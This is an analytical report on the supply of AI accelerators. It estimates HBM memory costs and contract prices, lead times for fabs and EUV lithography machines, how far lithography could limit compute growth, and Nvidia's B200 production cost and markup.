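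Designers can also put less memory on each accelerator, which lets them build more accelerators from scarce memory if they have enough logic wafers and packaging. SK Hynix said in October that some customers were moving to shorter stacks, and that its supply plans allowed for a possible switch from twelve-layer HBM4 to eight-layer HBM4E. It took the requests for shorter stacks as proof that demand overwhelms supply. Twelve-layer stacks for a million accelerators contain enough dies for 1.5 million accelerators with eight-layer stacks. Each accelerator would have a third less memory, assuming each die holds the same amount, but could keep most of its bandwidth because the number of data lines doesn't depend on the number of layers.

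### Memory's share of component cost

HBM is the largest part of chip designers' spending on components. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of the four largest designers' combined component spending rose from 52 percent in the first quarter of 2024 to 63 percent in the last quarter of 2025, while packaging fell from 19 to 15 percent and logic stayed at 13 to 14 percent.

Epoch AI gives two uncertainty ranges for each share. The narrower one varies only the cost of memory, and the wider one sets the cost of memory at one extreme and the cost of every other component at the opposite extreme.

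| Quarter | Memory's share | Only memory's cost varies | All costs at opposite extremes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2024 | 52% | 48–56% | 42–62% |
| Q4 2025 | 63% | 60–67% | 54–73% |

A rise in the share is likely because the narrower ranges don't overlap, though its size is uncertain. The wider ranges do overlap, so a constant share is possible, but only if several estimates are badly wrong in just the right directions.

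Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for around $20 billion of the increase. Combined with HBM's share of the total each year, this implies that HBM spending grew from about $12 billion to $32 billion. Much of that growth paid for more chips and more memory per chip, so it isn't a measure of price inflation.

Memory prices matter more to designers than wafer prices. If HBM prices had doubled in 2025, the four designers' component bill would have risen by about 60 percent, compared with 13 percent if logic wafer prices had doubled. Designers could still afford the higher HBM prices, because an accelerator sells for several times its manufacturing cost.

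The price of ordinary memory also affects buyers of whole data centres. Dylan Patel estimates that memory accounts for around 30 percent of the roughly $600 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026, apparently including the margin that Nvidia adds when it resells memory. When memory gets more expensive, the same budget buys fewer servers, even if accelerator prices don't change.

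### The price reversal of 2026

Until 2026, HBM earned memory makers higher margins than ordinary DRAM, so they had good reason to shift wafers to it. Ordinary DRAM then became much more expensive, while most HBM sold at prices set earlier. Micron, for instance, had agreed on the price and volume of its entire 2026 HBM supply by December 2025. By March, Chiam and colleagues found that margins on ordinary DRAM were close to or above those on contracted HBM. They concluded that buyers would have to pay more than the contract price for additional HBM, and that the 2027 negotiations would reflect this.

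Dylan Patel says the price of phone memory rose from $3 or $4 per gigabyte to about $12. If a wafer yields four times as many gigabytes of ordinary DRAM as of HBM, HBM used to have to sell for $12 to $16 per gigabyte to match ordinary DRAM's revenue per wafer, and now has to sell for about $48. At these break-even prices, the memory for an accelerator with 288 gigabytes rises from between $3,500 and $4,600 to about $13,800. This estimate leaves out the cost of stacking and treats phone memory as typical of all ordinary DRAM, so it is only a rough guide to the pressure on HBM prices.

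The 2027 contracts went as Chiam and colleagues expected. According to 鲍 in *美光电话会*, Micron has agreed contracts for the vast majority of its 2027 HBM supply at significantly higher prices, which narrow the margin gap with ordinary DRAM. SK Hynix has also settled its 2027 prices and volumes and expects the gap to shrink meaningfully, 박 (2026) reports in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*. Samsung sold its 2027 HBM at what it called target prices. These descriptions are relative and give no prices per stack, but Micron and SK Hynix describe the gap only as narrowing, so a wafer may still earn more as ordinary DRAM in 2027.

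Memory makers don't decide how much HBM to make on price alone. Micron keeps its share of the HBM market in line with its share of all DRAM so that it can serve its other customers, according to 杨 in *手握千亿美元保底长单*. Samsung had the same target and says it reached it in the third quarter of 2026. A buyer who offers more for HBM may therefore get less extra supply than margins alone would suggest.

Micron reported that its DRAM prices rose by a percentage in the high teens in the quarter to early September, compared with the previous quarter, while the bits it shipped rose by only a mid-single-digit percentage. Dividing the rise in shipments by the rise in prices gives a supply elasticity of about 0.3. At that elasticity, doubling spending would buy less than 20 percent more memory. The true elasticity may be even lower, since Micron would have shipped some of the extra bits without the price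 rise. SK Hynix, however, expects its DRAM shipments to rise by around 25 percent in the last quarter of 2026 alone, as its new M15X factory approaches full output. It started building that factory before prices rose, so most of the increase belongs in the supply equation's capacity term, *A*, and not in the elasticity.

### How much memory could phones and PCs release?

US designers got a one-time increase in HBM supply when new US export controls closed the Chinese market. China was a major buyer of HBM in 2024, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks there in December alone, for about $1.4 billion. After the controls, that supply became available to Nvidia and other US designers, which accounts for part of the rise in their share of world HBM during 2025.

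Consumer devices are the next place to look. Chiam and colleagues calculated how much DRAM a fall in consumer shipments would release in 2026. They note that a 25 percent fall would free bits equal to nearly 80 percent of the year's HBM demand. But these are bits of ordinary DRAM, and memory makers need the wafer capacity of three or four of them to make one bit of HBM. The last two columns make that conversion:

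| Fall in consumer shipments | DRAM released (million gigabits) | Share of total DRAM demand | As HBM, ratio 3 (share of HBM demand) | As HBM, ratio 4 (share of HBM demand) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 11,076 | 3% | 11% | 8% |
| 25% | 27,690 | 7% | 27% | 20% |
| 50% | 55,390 | 14% | 53% | 40% |

At a ratio of four, even the smallest cut would provide the HBM for about 1.2 million Rubins. A 10 percent cut in phone makers' N3 wafers would supply logic for only about 280,000, or perhaps twice that, so in this scenario designers would run out of logic before HBM.

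AI designers won't get all of the memory capacity freed by falling consumer shipments. Chiam and colleagues expected those shipments to fall by 10 to 15 percent and believed that memory makers had already planned for this, so only a larger fall would free more capacity. They also expected growth in server demand to exceed the capacity freed. As long as ordinary DRAM is more profitable than HBM, memory makers have little reason to turn the freed wafers into HBM, and they would need more stacking and testing equipment to do so.

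A larger fall is possible. Dylan Patel expected smartphone sales to drop 27 percent in 2026, from about 1.1 billion to 800 million, and then to 500 or 600 million in 2027. Most of the decline would be in cheap phones, which contain less memory, so the percentage of phone memory released would be smaller than the percentage drop in sales. He also says that consumer devices use more than half of all memory, whereas the scenarios imply 28 percent of DRAM. He may have been counting flash storage. If he meant DRAM, each cut would release almost twice as much as the table shows.

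Micron's sales reflect the shift away from consumers. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reports that the client business was Micron's only unit to ship less memory than in the previous quarter.

### What is left to buy

Little of the HBM due in 2027 is still for sale. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*, reports that Samsung's is sold out and that customers keep asking for more. SK Hynix says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029 and that customers are asking for more than twice the HBM it can supply.

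The 2029 date is based partly on demand that SK Hynix is still negotiating. The company has signed long-term contracts with 14 customers for a little over half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. Requests for twice the available supply may also exaggerate demand, because buyers in a shortage often ask for more than they need or approach several suppliers at once.

Forecasts for the end of the shortage have nevertheless moved later. In October 2025, SK Hynix expected HBM to stay tight through 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *HBM Supply Shortage to Continue Through 2027* (2025). A year later, it expected the shortage of memory in general to last through 2030, according to Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026). Samsung expects tight supply through 2028, and Micron's chief executive does not foresee a date when supply will catch up. All three companies benefit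 when customers believe these forecasts and sign contracts early.

Customers are backing their orders with cash, which is better evidence than a seller's forecast. Micron has signed 26 multi-year contracts under which customers pay for an agreed quantity whether or not they take it. By June, customers had committed $22 billion in deposits and other guarantees under the first 16, and by the end of September the total was $32 billion, most of it in cash. The first 16 usually run for five years and set a minimum and maximum price. SK Hynix's contracts also include deposits, and their prices follow the market within an agreed range. A customer with a price ceiling may pay much less than a new customer for the same memory, so average contract prices can understate the cost of memory for an additional accelerator.

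Epoch AI cites reports that some customers have even offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the ASML lithography machines to equip them. Such money can secure an allocation in 2027, but it can't add much memory that year. Micron is raising its own capital expenditure mainly for cleanroom space that will open from late 2028.

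## How long does new capacity take to build?

Some stages take less time than building Micron's new cleanrooms. A buyer with an allocation can get finished accelerators in months, while a new factory can take four or five years to build.

### The wait at each stage

In a 2025 essay on lead times, Epoch AI estimated that buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes about half a year. For example, Meta needed six months to add 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s. That estimate assumes the supplier has spare capacity, and buyers who order late now wait longer. According to Dylan Patel, Google asked TSMC for more TPU production in late 2025, and TSMC offered perhaps 5 to 10 percent more for 2026 and suggested 2027 for anything beyond that. Patel inferred this from supply-chain data, so the details may be wrong, but his account is consistent with the shortage of N3 wafers.

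Packaging capacity is quicker to add. The equipment arrives in months, and Dylan Patel describes CoWoS as much simpler than making the chips themselves.

Cleanrooms take about two years to build, and Dylan Patel considers them the main limit on chipmaking in 2026 and 2027. Memory makers started building late, so he expects them to add no significant cleanroom space until late 2027 or 2028. Micron shortened the wait by buying an existing factory from a Taiwanese maker of older chips.

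If a fab (a chip factory) still has room, its owner can upgrade it with new machines. Epoch AI estimates that this takes about two years, with 12 to 18 months spent waiting for equipment and the rest spent installing it and raising the yield. Improving the machines already in place is faster. In a video on its July results, ASML (2026) said that many of its upgrades are largely software and take up little machine time.

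Epoch AI estimates that a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years. Construction in the United States takes two and a half to three of those years, and permits and preparation take up much of the rest. Dylan Patel also puts construction at two to three years. TSMC's new N3 factories can add capacity sooner only because TSMC started them early.

The most advanced fabs also need ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. By July 2026, ASML had nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027, so a chipmaker ordering at the end of 2026 will probably get its machine in 2028. ASML then has to take the machine apart, fly it to the customer, reassemble it and test it again, which Dylan Patel says takes many months.

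| Stage | Current wait | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordered accelerators | about 6 months with an allocation, over a year without | Epoch AI, Dylan Patel |
| Packaging equipment | 7–9 months or more | Chen |
| Cleanroom | about 2 years | Dylan Patel |
| Upgrade of an existing fab | about 2 years | Epoch AI |
| New leading-edge fab | 4–5 years, including permits | Epoch AI |
| EUV machine | 1–2 years for an order placed now | ASML's order book |

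Some of these waits can overlap. A chipmaker can order machines while builders work on the cleanroom. Packaging lines, data centres and power plants can also go up at the same time. But the machines can't go in before the cleanroom is ready, and engineers can't improve the yield until the machines are running.

Suppose a cleanroom takes two years to build, the machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and installation and yield improvement take another 6 to 12 months. Done one after the other, these steps take three and a half to four and a half years. If the machines arrive by the time the cleanroom opens, the total falls to two and a half to three years. To save that time, the chipmaker has to commit to buying the machines before it knows how strong demand will be when they start production.

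### Why suppliers expand cautiously

A lithography machine bought in 2020 may still be in use in 2030, but customers seldom forecast more than a few years ahead. If demand disappears, the owner still has to pay for the factory.

In a hypothetical case, a factory costs $20 billion. It earns $30 billion over its life, after running costs, if demand holds up, and nothing if demand collapses. The supplier would therefore gain $10 billion or lose $20 billion, so it can expect a profit only if the chance of demand holding up is above two thirds.

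A buyer can lower that threshold with a deposit that counts towards later purchases, and that the supplier keeps if the buyer walks away:

> required chance of good demand = (cost − deposit) ÷ (lifetime earnings − deposit)

A $10 billion deposit lowers the required chance to one half, and a $15 billion deposit lowers it to one third. The buyer then bears part of the loss if demand collapses.

Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building new fabs. Dylan Patel argues that by 2024 it was clear that AI models would need much more memory, because reasoning models process longer texts. By his account, memory prices took about a year to reflect this, and the makers took another three to six months to start building. Construction takes two more years, so the extra memory arrives more than three years after the first signs of demand.

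TSMC is cautious too. Dylan Patel says TSMC gives Amazon wafers more readily for Graviton processors than for Trainium accelerators, because it expects ordinary processors to be a steadier business. He thinks this caution compounds along the supply chain, because AI developers know how much compute they want, Nvidia plans for a little less, and each supplier further up plans for less still. If four companies in a row each planned for 10 percent less than their customer wanted, the last would build for about 66 percent of the original demand.

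Some of this discounting is sensible. Apple, for example, has traditionally ordered about 10 percent more chips than it needed, then cut its orders during the year.

In 2025, ASML told its optics supplier, Zeiss, to prepare for far fewer immersion machines than customers turned out to want. Fabs use these older lithography machines alongside EUV. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the low forecast led to a weak first half of 2026, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the July earnings call.

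### How buyers take on the risk

Nvidia got most of TSMC's N3 supply partly by committing early. Dylan Patel says it signed non-cancellable, non-returnable orders, and may have paid deposits, well before Google and Amazon did. Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Jensen Huang* puts Nvidia's purchase commitments at almost $100 billion in early 2026. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says suppliers also invest without a contract, because he persuades their chief executives that demand is coming and because they trust Nvidia to sell what they make.

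Memory makers such as Micron shift risk to buyers in the same way by collecting deposits. These commitments also encourage investment. ASML said in July that chipmakers were more willing to commit to new machines because they were signing long-term agreements with their own customers.

By then, ASML was itself preparing to make about 110 EUV machines in 2028 without orders for all of them. Dassen said the company was acting on demand signals. So suppliers were less cautious in mid-2026 than Dylan Patel had described in March, but most of the capacity they decided on in mid-2026 will arrive in 2028 or later.

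### Epoch AI's argument that long lead times slow growth

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that lead times would soon slow the growth of AI compute, even if investors had enough money. The argument has four steps:

1. Very large investments in compute are risky. A thousandfold expansion would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn.
2. Investors therefore expand in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and wait for each stage to produce a product and revenue before they pay for the next.
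3. Bigger stages take longer. A company can rent up to $30 million of compute almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion of GPUs takes about half a year, and a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. At $300 billion, the industry needs new fabs, which take four to five years. On average, each tenfold increase adds about a year.
4. Investors therefore wait longer and longer between stages, and compute grows more slowly.

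OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion in a little over five years, around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

The delay depends heavily on the second step. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so the lead time rises by less than two years. The rest of the five-year delay comes from investors waiting for results at every stage. Epoch AI is also inconsistent about the size of the effect. Near the end of the essay, it says the lead time grows by eight months per tenfold increase and that four months is plausible.

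The argument is about a developer's total compute. Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one to two years if developers used a larger share of their compute for training.

### What happened in 2026

One of Epoch AI's objections to its own argument was that investors might find ways to judge returns without waiting for each new stage. This is roughly what happened, because existing models brought in revenue so quickly. By Dylan Patel's figures, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $4 billion in January 2026 and by $6 billion in February, and a shortage of compute was limiting its growth.

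Buyers responded by ordering several stages at once. Google's 2026 budget includes deposits on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that by October some chipmakers wanted to order EUV machines for 2029 and even 2030.

Overlapping orders remove most of the slowdown caused by long construction times. If a company starts a bigger factory every year and each takes three years to build, a bigger factory still opens every year. Growth slows only if the company waits for one factory to open before starting the next.

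Dylan Patel's figures for OpenAI show no slowdown yet. He measures compute by the power the servers draw, and says OpenAI's grew from 0.6 gigawatts to 2 during 2025. He forecasts more than 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and about 12 by the end of 2027. At roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, 12 gigawatts would cost about $600 billion. That cost includes buildings and power equipment, which Epoch AI's $15 billion may leave out. If OpenAI comes close to these forecasts, a trillion-dollar stock of compute would arrive much closer to 2030 than to 2035.

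Epoch AI's other main objection was that companies might shorten the lead times. They have done so for data centres. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Amazon has built some in as little as eight months, while Epoch AI gives one to two years as typical. Power also looks easier to get than it did, since developers can use ship engines, fuel cells or batteries when the usual turbines are sold out. But fabs still take years, and the wait for EUV machines has grown.

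The 2026 record therefore supports Epoch AI's claim that chip factories have long lead times, but not its assumption that investors wait for results before ordering more. If revenue disappoints, investors might start waiting, and the slowdown Epoch AI described could still happen.

### How many lithography machines a gigawatt needs

Dylan Patel expects ASML's output to become the main limit on AI compute by 2028 or 2029. An EUV machine prints one layer of a chip's pattern across a wafer in each pass, and an N3 wafer needs about 20 such passes. He works out how many machines it takes to supply one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems per year:

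| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EUV passes for N3 wafers | 55,000 wafers × 20 passes | 1.1 million |
| EUV passes for other wafers | 6,000 5-nanometre and 170,000 DRAM wafers | about 0.9 million |
| Total passes per gigawatt | 1.1 million + 0.9 million | about 2 million |
| Passes per machine per year | 75 wafers an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% uptime | about 590,000 |
| Machines per gigawatt | 2 million ÷ 590,000 | about 3.4 |

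He rounds this up to three and a half EUV machines per gigawatt. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 of these machines, and he expected ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and around 100 a year by 2030. That would bring the total to about 700, enough for 200 gigawatts of new AI systems a year if chipmakers used every machine only for AI.

This limit is well above the current pace, which Dylan Patel puts at 20 to 30 gigawatts a year. Even if AI got only half of the machines in 2030, it could add 100 gigawatts a year, about four times as much. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by then, which would take about a quarter of the 200 gigawatts a year that all of the machines could support. The limit becomes a problem when several companies have plans of that size.

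Three and a half machines cost about $1.2 billion, about 2 percent of the cost of the gigawatt they supply. AI companies could therefore pay much more for them, and *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that ASML's executives now see room to raise prices. A higher price would produce few extra machines in the short run, because the specialists who make the parts take a long time to train. Each machine needs a light source from San Diego, a stage from Connecticut that holds the pattern, and mirrors from Zeiss in Germany.

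### How firm the limit is

ASML could pass Dylan Patel's end-of-decade forecast for EUV machine production in 2028, two years early. In July, ASML (2026) expected to make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and planned to raise capacity by 30 percent for 2027, to about 85. It was also looking into another 30 percent increase for 2028, to about 110, which it can reach in its existing cleanrooms.

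This raises the ceiling only modestly, because most of the machines in use in 2030 will be ones that chipmakers already own or that ASML makes in the next two years. ASML's plans would bring the total from 275 machines to 535 by the end of 2028. If ASML then kept expanding by 30 percent a year, the total would reach about 865 by the end of 2030, roughly a quarter more than Dylan Patel's 700.

The speed of the machines matters more. Dylan Patel assumes 75 wafers an hour and deliberately leaves out future improvements. But *ASML Holding NV* (2026), a transcript of the company's October results interview, gives 230 wafers an hour for its current machines and 260 for a model due in 2027. The table shows the effect on his estimate for 700 machines:

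| Wafers per hour | Machines per gigawatt | Gigawatts a year, all machines for AI | Gigawatts a year, half for AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 | 3.4 | about 207 | about 103 |
| 150 | 1.7 | about 414 | about 207 |
| 230 | 1.1 | about 635 | about 317 |

The true average is probably between 75 and 230. Many installed machines are older and slower, and manufacturers' ratings are usually higher than what factories achieve in daily use. Still, a threefold gap is large, and if the average is near the middle, lithography would become the main limit later than Dylan Patel expects.

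Dassen said that ASML's 30 percent increase in machines for 2027 would bring customers about 45 percent more new wafer capacity, because the newer models are faster. Upgrades to older machines would add further capacity.

### Huang's answer

Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that no supply bottleneck lasts longer than two or three years, including the one in EUV machines. He said suppliers need only a signal of demand: "Once you can build one, you can build ten." If TSMC is convinced demand is coming, it will order more machines and ASML will build them. His example is CoWoS, which the industry expanded so quickly that it went from being the main limit to one of several within about two years. He worries more about the supply of energy, plumbers and electricians.

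CoWoS is a favourable example because its equipment arrives in months and the process is relatively simple. EUV machines are a harder test. ASML's plans would almost double their number in the three years to the end of 2028, which fits Huang's claim that suppliers can expand within that time. But Dwarkesh Patel had asked how the number could double every year, which would mean eight times as many machines after three years, and ASML has announced nothing close to that.

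The October results interview is also evidence against Huang's view. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that raising capacity by 30 percent in both 2027 and 2028 would not meet demand, and that the company was looking for ways to add more, especially from 2028. ASML had started building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September. The demand signal that Huang asked for has clearly arrived, yet customers still expect shortages until at least 2028.

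Both men have an interest in their answers, since Huang needs customers and investors to believe that Nvidia can keep growing, and Dylan Patel's company sells research on bottlenecks. They also mean different things by a bottleneck. Huang is talking about how long any single shortage lasts, while Dylan Patel is talking about what limits the whole industry as one shortage follows another. Packaging, memory and cleanrooms could each be scarce for only two or three years, but if the shortages came one after another, a buyer could still face one for most of the decade.

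Older factories could add some capacity. Dwarkesh Patel asked Huang and Dylan Patel whether designers could return to 7-nanometre chips, which don't depend on EUV machines. Huang said he would do it "in a heartbeat" if leading-edge capacity were never going to grow again, but that otherwise the research and development would cost too much. Dylan Patel thinks it could happen if compute becomes valuable enough. He thinks the loss in performance would be larger than the difference in peak speed, because models would have to be spread over more chips, and data moves much more slowly between chips than within one. A new design would also take a year or more, so these chips would add little compute before 2028.

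The two forecasts are similar for the next one to three years. Huang calls chip capacity a problem that takes two or three years to solve, which is nearly the whole period. Dylan Patel expects cleanrooms to limit output through 2027 and lithography to become the limit in 2028 or 2029. Under either forecast, most of the chips that a larger budget could buy before 2028 have to come from factories that already exist or are under construction.

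## How much of an accelerator's price is markup?

Factories can add little output before 2028, so competition between buyers can keep an accelerator's price far above its production cost. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates the production cost of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip with 192 gigabytes of HBM. Buyers reportedly pay $30,000 to $40,000 for one.

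### What a B200 costs to make

The $6,400 is a manufacturing cost, meaning what Nvidia pays for the parts and assembly of one working chip:

| Item | Cost | Share of total | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HBM | $2,900 | 45% | 192 gigabytes at $14–17 each |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% | Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging revenue, divided by 4.5–5.0 million chips |
| Losses in packaging | $1,000 | 16% | 65–95% of packages work |
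| Logic | $900 | 14% | two dies from a $17,000 wafer, with 40–70% of dies usable |
| Auxiliary parts | about $500 | 8% | power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing |

The $500 for auxiliary parts is what remains of the total after subtracting the other items.

Nvidia and its suppliers publish few of these numbers, so Epoch AI gave each uncertain input a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value from every range and adds up the cost. The result is a spread of possible costs centred on about $6,400.

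Most of the table is easy to check by hand. At $15 per gigabyte, 192 gigabytes of HBM cost $2,880. A wafer has room for 88 dies of 800 square millimetres if no area is wasted, and Epoch AI's result implies about 63 dies per wafer. If 60 percent of those 63 work, each good die costs about $450 and the pair about $900.

Packaging losses are harder to estimate. If 80 percent of packages work, Nvidia has to buy 1.25 sets of parts for every chip it can sell. This raises the cost of dies and memory from $3,800 to $4,750 per sellable chip, a loss of $950. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for the loss is $420 to $1,700, which corresponds to yields of roughly 90 and 69 percent. Blackwell's packaging yields have improved since its launch, so the loss has probably moved towards the lower end of that range.

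The packaging estimate is the most indirect. Epoch AI started with TSMC's revenue from advanced packaging, assumed that 70 to 85 percent of it came from CoWoS, and assigned Nvidia 63 to 70 percent of that, in line with its share of CoWoS capacity. But Nvidia's share of revenue can differ from its share of capacity, because some packages cost more per wafer than others. Blackwell's packages are large and complex, so Epoch AI raised Nvidia's share of revenue by up to 30 percent. Even if packaging cost 30 percent more or less than estimated, the total cost would change by about $330, or 5 percent.

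The HBM price is more doubtful, because $14 to $17 per gigabyte is a narrow range for a price that each customer negotiates separately. HBM is also the largest component cost. At $20 per gigabyte, a B200 would cost about $1,200 more to make, which is more than the cost of all its logic.

### From cost to markup

Gross margin is the share of the selling price left after the direct cost of making the product. Markup is the price divided by the manufacturing cost. One can be worked out from the other:

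> markup = 1 ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A gross margin of 75 percent is therefore a fourfold markup, and 80 percent is a fivefold markup. For the B200:

| Selling price | Gross profit per chip | Gross margin | Markup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $30,000 | $23,600 | 79% | 4.7 |
| $35,000 | $28,600 | 82% | 5.5 |
| $40,000 | $33,600 | 84% | 6.3 |

Epoch AI puts the margin at about 80 percent, which fits the lower end of the price range. Some assumptions in the cost estimate are weak, but at a price of $35,000, an error of $1,000 in the manufacturing cost changes the margin by only about 3 percentage points. The uncertainty about the selling price matters more.

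### Why Nvidia's overall margin is lower

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up from 73.4 percent a year earlier. At that margin, revenue is just under four times the cost of goods sold, compared with about five times for the B200 alone.

Products outside the data centre explain only about one percentage point of the difference. S&P Global puts the gross margin on Nvidia's gaming business at about 58 percent for the quarter to July. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* shows that edge computing, the segment that includes gaming, brought in $7.2 billion of the quarter's $96.2 billion in revenue. If the whole segment earned a 58 percent margin, the data-centre business earned about 76 percent, compared with 75 percent for the company as a whole.

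Servers probably explain most of the remaining gap. Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips inside larger systems, with processors, circuit boards and networking equipment that are likely to carry lower margins. Suppose Nvidia sells a B200 for $35,000 with $10,000 of other equipment that costs it $5,000. Its margin is 82 percent on the chip, 50 percent on the other equipment and 75 percent on the package. These numbers are invented, but they show that a modest amount of lower-margin equipment is enough to close the gap.

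The company-wide figure also includes the cost of chips that Nvidia makes and can't sell. In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on the H20, a chip it had designed for China. Based on its accounts, Nvidia's gross margin that quarter was about 61 percent, and would have been about 71 percent without the charge. The B200 estimate excludes this kind of cost because it covers only a working chip that is sold.

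### Research, software and other expenses

Neither margin subtracts spending on research and development, software or sales staff. Nvidia records these as operating expenses, which came to $9.2 billion in the October quarter, or about 8 percent of revenue. After these expenses, Nvidia's operating income was $77.5 billion, or 67 percent of revenue.

Spreading these expenses over all sales would add about $2,800 to the cost of a B200 that sells for $35,000. The total cost would rise from $6,400 to $9,200, and the markup would fall from 5.5 to 3.8. The higher cost is relevant to whether Nvidia can stay in business, since it has to recover its research costs. Making one more B200 still costs about $6,400, because Nvidia doesn't have to repeat the research.

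Part of the markup is for chip designs and software that competitors have struggled to match, and Nvidia could charge for those even if TSMC had spare capacity. Scarcity rent is the part of the price that would disappear if supply could expand freely, and a gross margin can't separate it from the rest. Nvidia's gross margin rose by less than 3 percentage points between July 2025 and July 2026, while wafers and memory became much scarcer. The margin would probably have risen more if Nvidia had charged as much as the shortage allowed.

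### Other companies' profits inside the cost

Nvidia's costs include its suppliers' markups, which are also high. 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* that TSMC's gross margin was 66.4 percent and its operating margin 58.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026. That gross margin means TSMC's revenue was about three times its cost of sales. The gross margin was even higher in the second quarter, before TSMC began to ship more of its new 2-nanometre chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

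Memory makers have done even better from the shortage. SK Hynix's operating profit for the third quarter was $62.8 billion, according to Nam. TSMC's revenue and operating margin imply a profit of about $27 billion for the same quarter, less than half as much. Tom's Hardware puts Micron's margin on consumer memory at 88 percent, higher than Nvidia's. HBM sold under older contracts probably has a lower margin.

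These margins allow a rough estimate of what it costs the whole chain to make a B200. Assume that TSMC earns its average margin on the logic and packaging, that memory makers earn between 50 and 75 percent on HBM, and that the auxiliary parts contain no profit at all. A chip that sells for $35,000 then divides up like this:

| Part of the price | Amount | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia's gross profit | $28,600 | 82% |
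| Gross profit of TSMC and the memory maker | $3,300–4,200 | 9–12% |
| Remaining cost | $2,200–3,100 | 6–9% |

More than half of Nvidia's manufacturing cost is thus gross profit for its suppliers. Once that profit is subtracted from the cost, the markup is a factor of 11 to 16, because markups multiply along the supply chain. The remaining cost still includes the profits of companies further up the chain, such as ASML, whose machines TSMC and the memory makers have to pay for.

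The split is approximate. TSMC's average margin covers everything it makes, and older processes such as the one used for the B200 can earn more or less than that. The margin is also from late 2026, while the B200's component prices predate the rise in memory prices. Slightly lower supplier margins would make the suppliers' gross profit smaller than the remaining cost, but no reasonable change in these assumptions would stop Nvidia's share from being the largest, and Nvidia received by far the most profit when Blackwell went on sale.

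### How dearer memory changes the estimate

Higher memory prices have since shifted some of that profit to the memory makers. A B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory, so if 80 percent of packages work, each additional dollar per gigabyte raises its cost by $240 (192 ÷ 0.8). At the same yield, the increase is $360 for the B300, which has 288 gigabytes and now makes up much of Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI assumes that the B300's packaging costs 25 to 40 percent more than the B200's.

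| HBM price per gigabyte | Cost of a B200 | B200 gross margin at $35,000 | Cost of a B300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $15 | $6,400 | 82% | $8,600 |
| $19 | $7,400 | 79% | $10,000 |
| $30 | $10,000 | 71% | $14,000 |
| $48 | $14,300 | 59% | $20,400 |

The bottom row uses the price at which HBM4 would match phone memory's revenue per wafer. Nvidia almost certainly pays much less than that. Memory makers haven't published their contract prices, but Nvidia's forecasts provide some evidence of what it pays.

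On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, finance chief Colette Kress said memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and were heading higher. She forecast a gross margin of 74 percent for the October quarter and 71 to 72 percent for the quarter after that. The October quarter was slightly better than she expected, but Nvidia kept its forecast for the following quarter, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), a reprint of the press release.

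A fall in gross margin from 74.8 to 71.5 percent means the cost of making $100 worth of products rises from about $25 to $28.50, or by 13 percent. If memory accounts for half of that cost and nothing else changes, Nvidia's memory has become about 26 percent more expensive. The same increase would raise the B200's HBM from $15 to about $19 per gigabyte and the cost of the chip to about $7,400. The fall in margin is partly due to the switch from Blackwell to Rubin, which has its own costs and prices, so the true increase in memory prices could be well above or below 26 percent. The estimate is still far below the more than threefold increase in HBM prices that would make a B200 cost $14,000 or more.

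Nvidia's long-term orders may have protected it from much of the increase in memory prices. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the three months to July 2026, which Nvidia attributes mainly to memory. The protection will weaken in 2027, when new HBM contracts take effect at significantly higher prices. If the price of HBM doubled from $15 to $30 per gigabyte, a B200 would cost about $10,000 to make.

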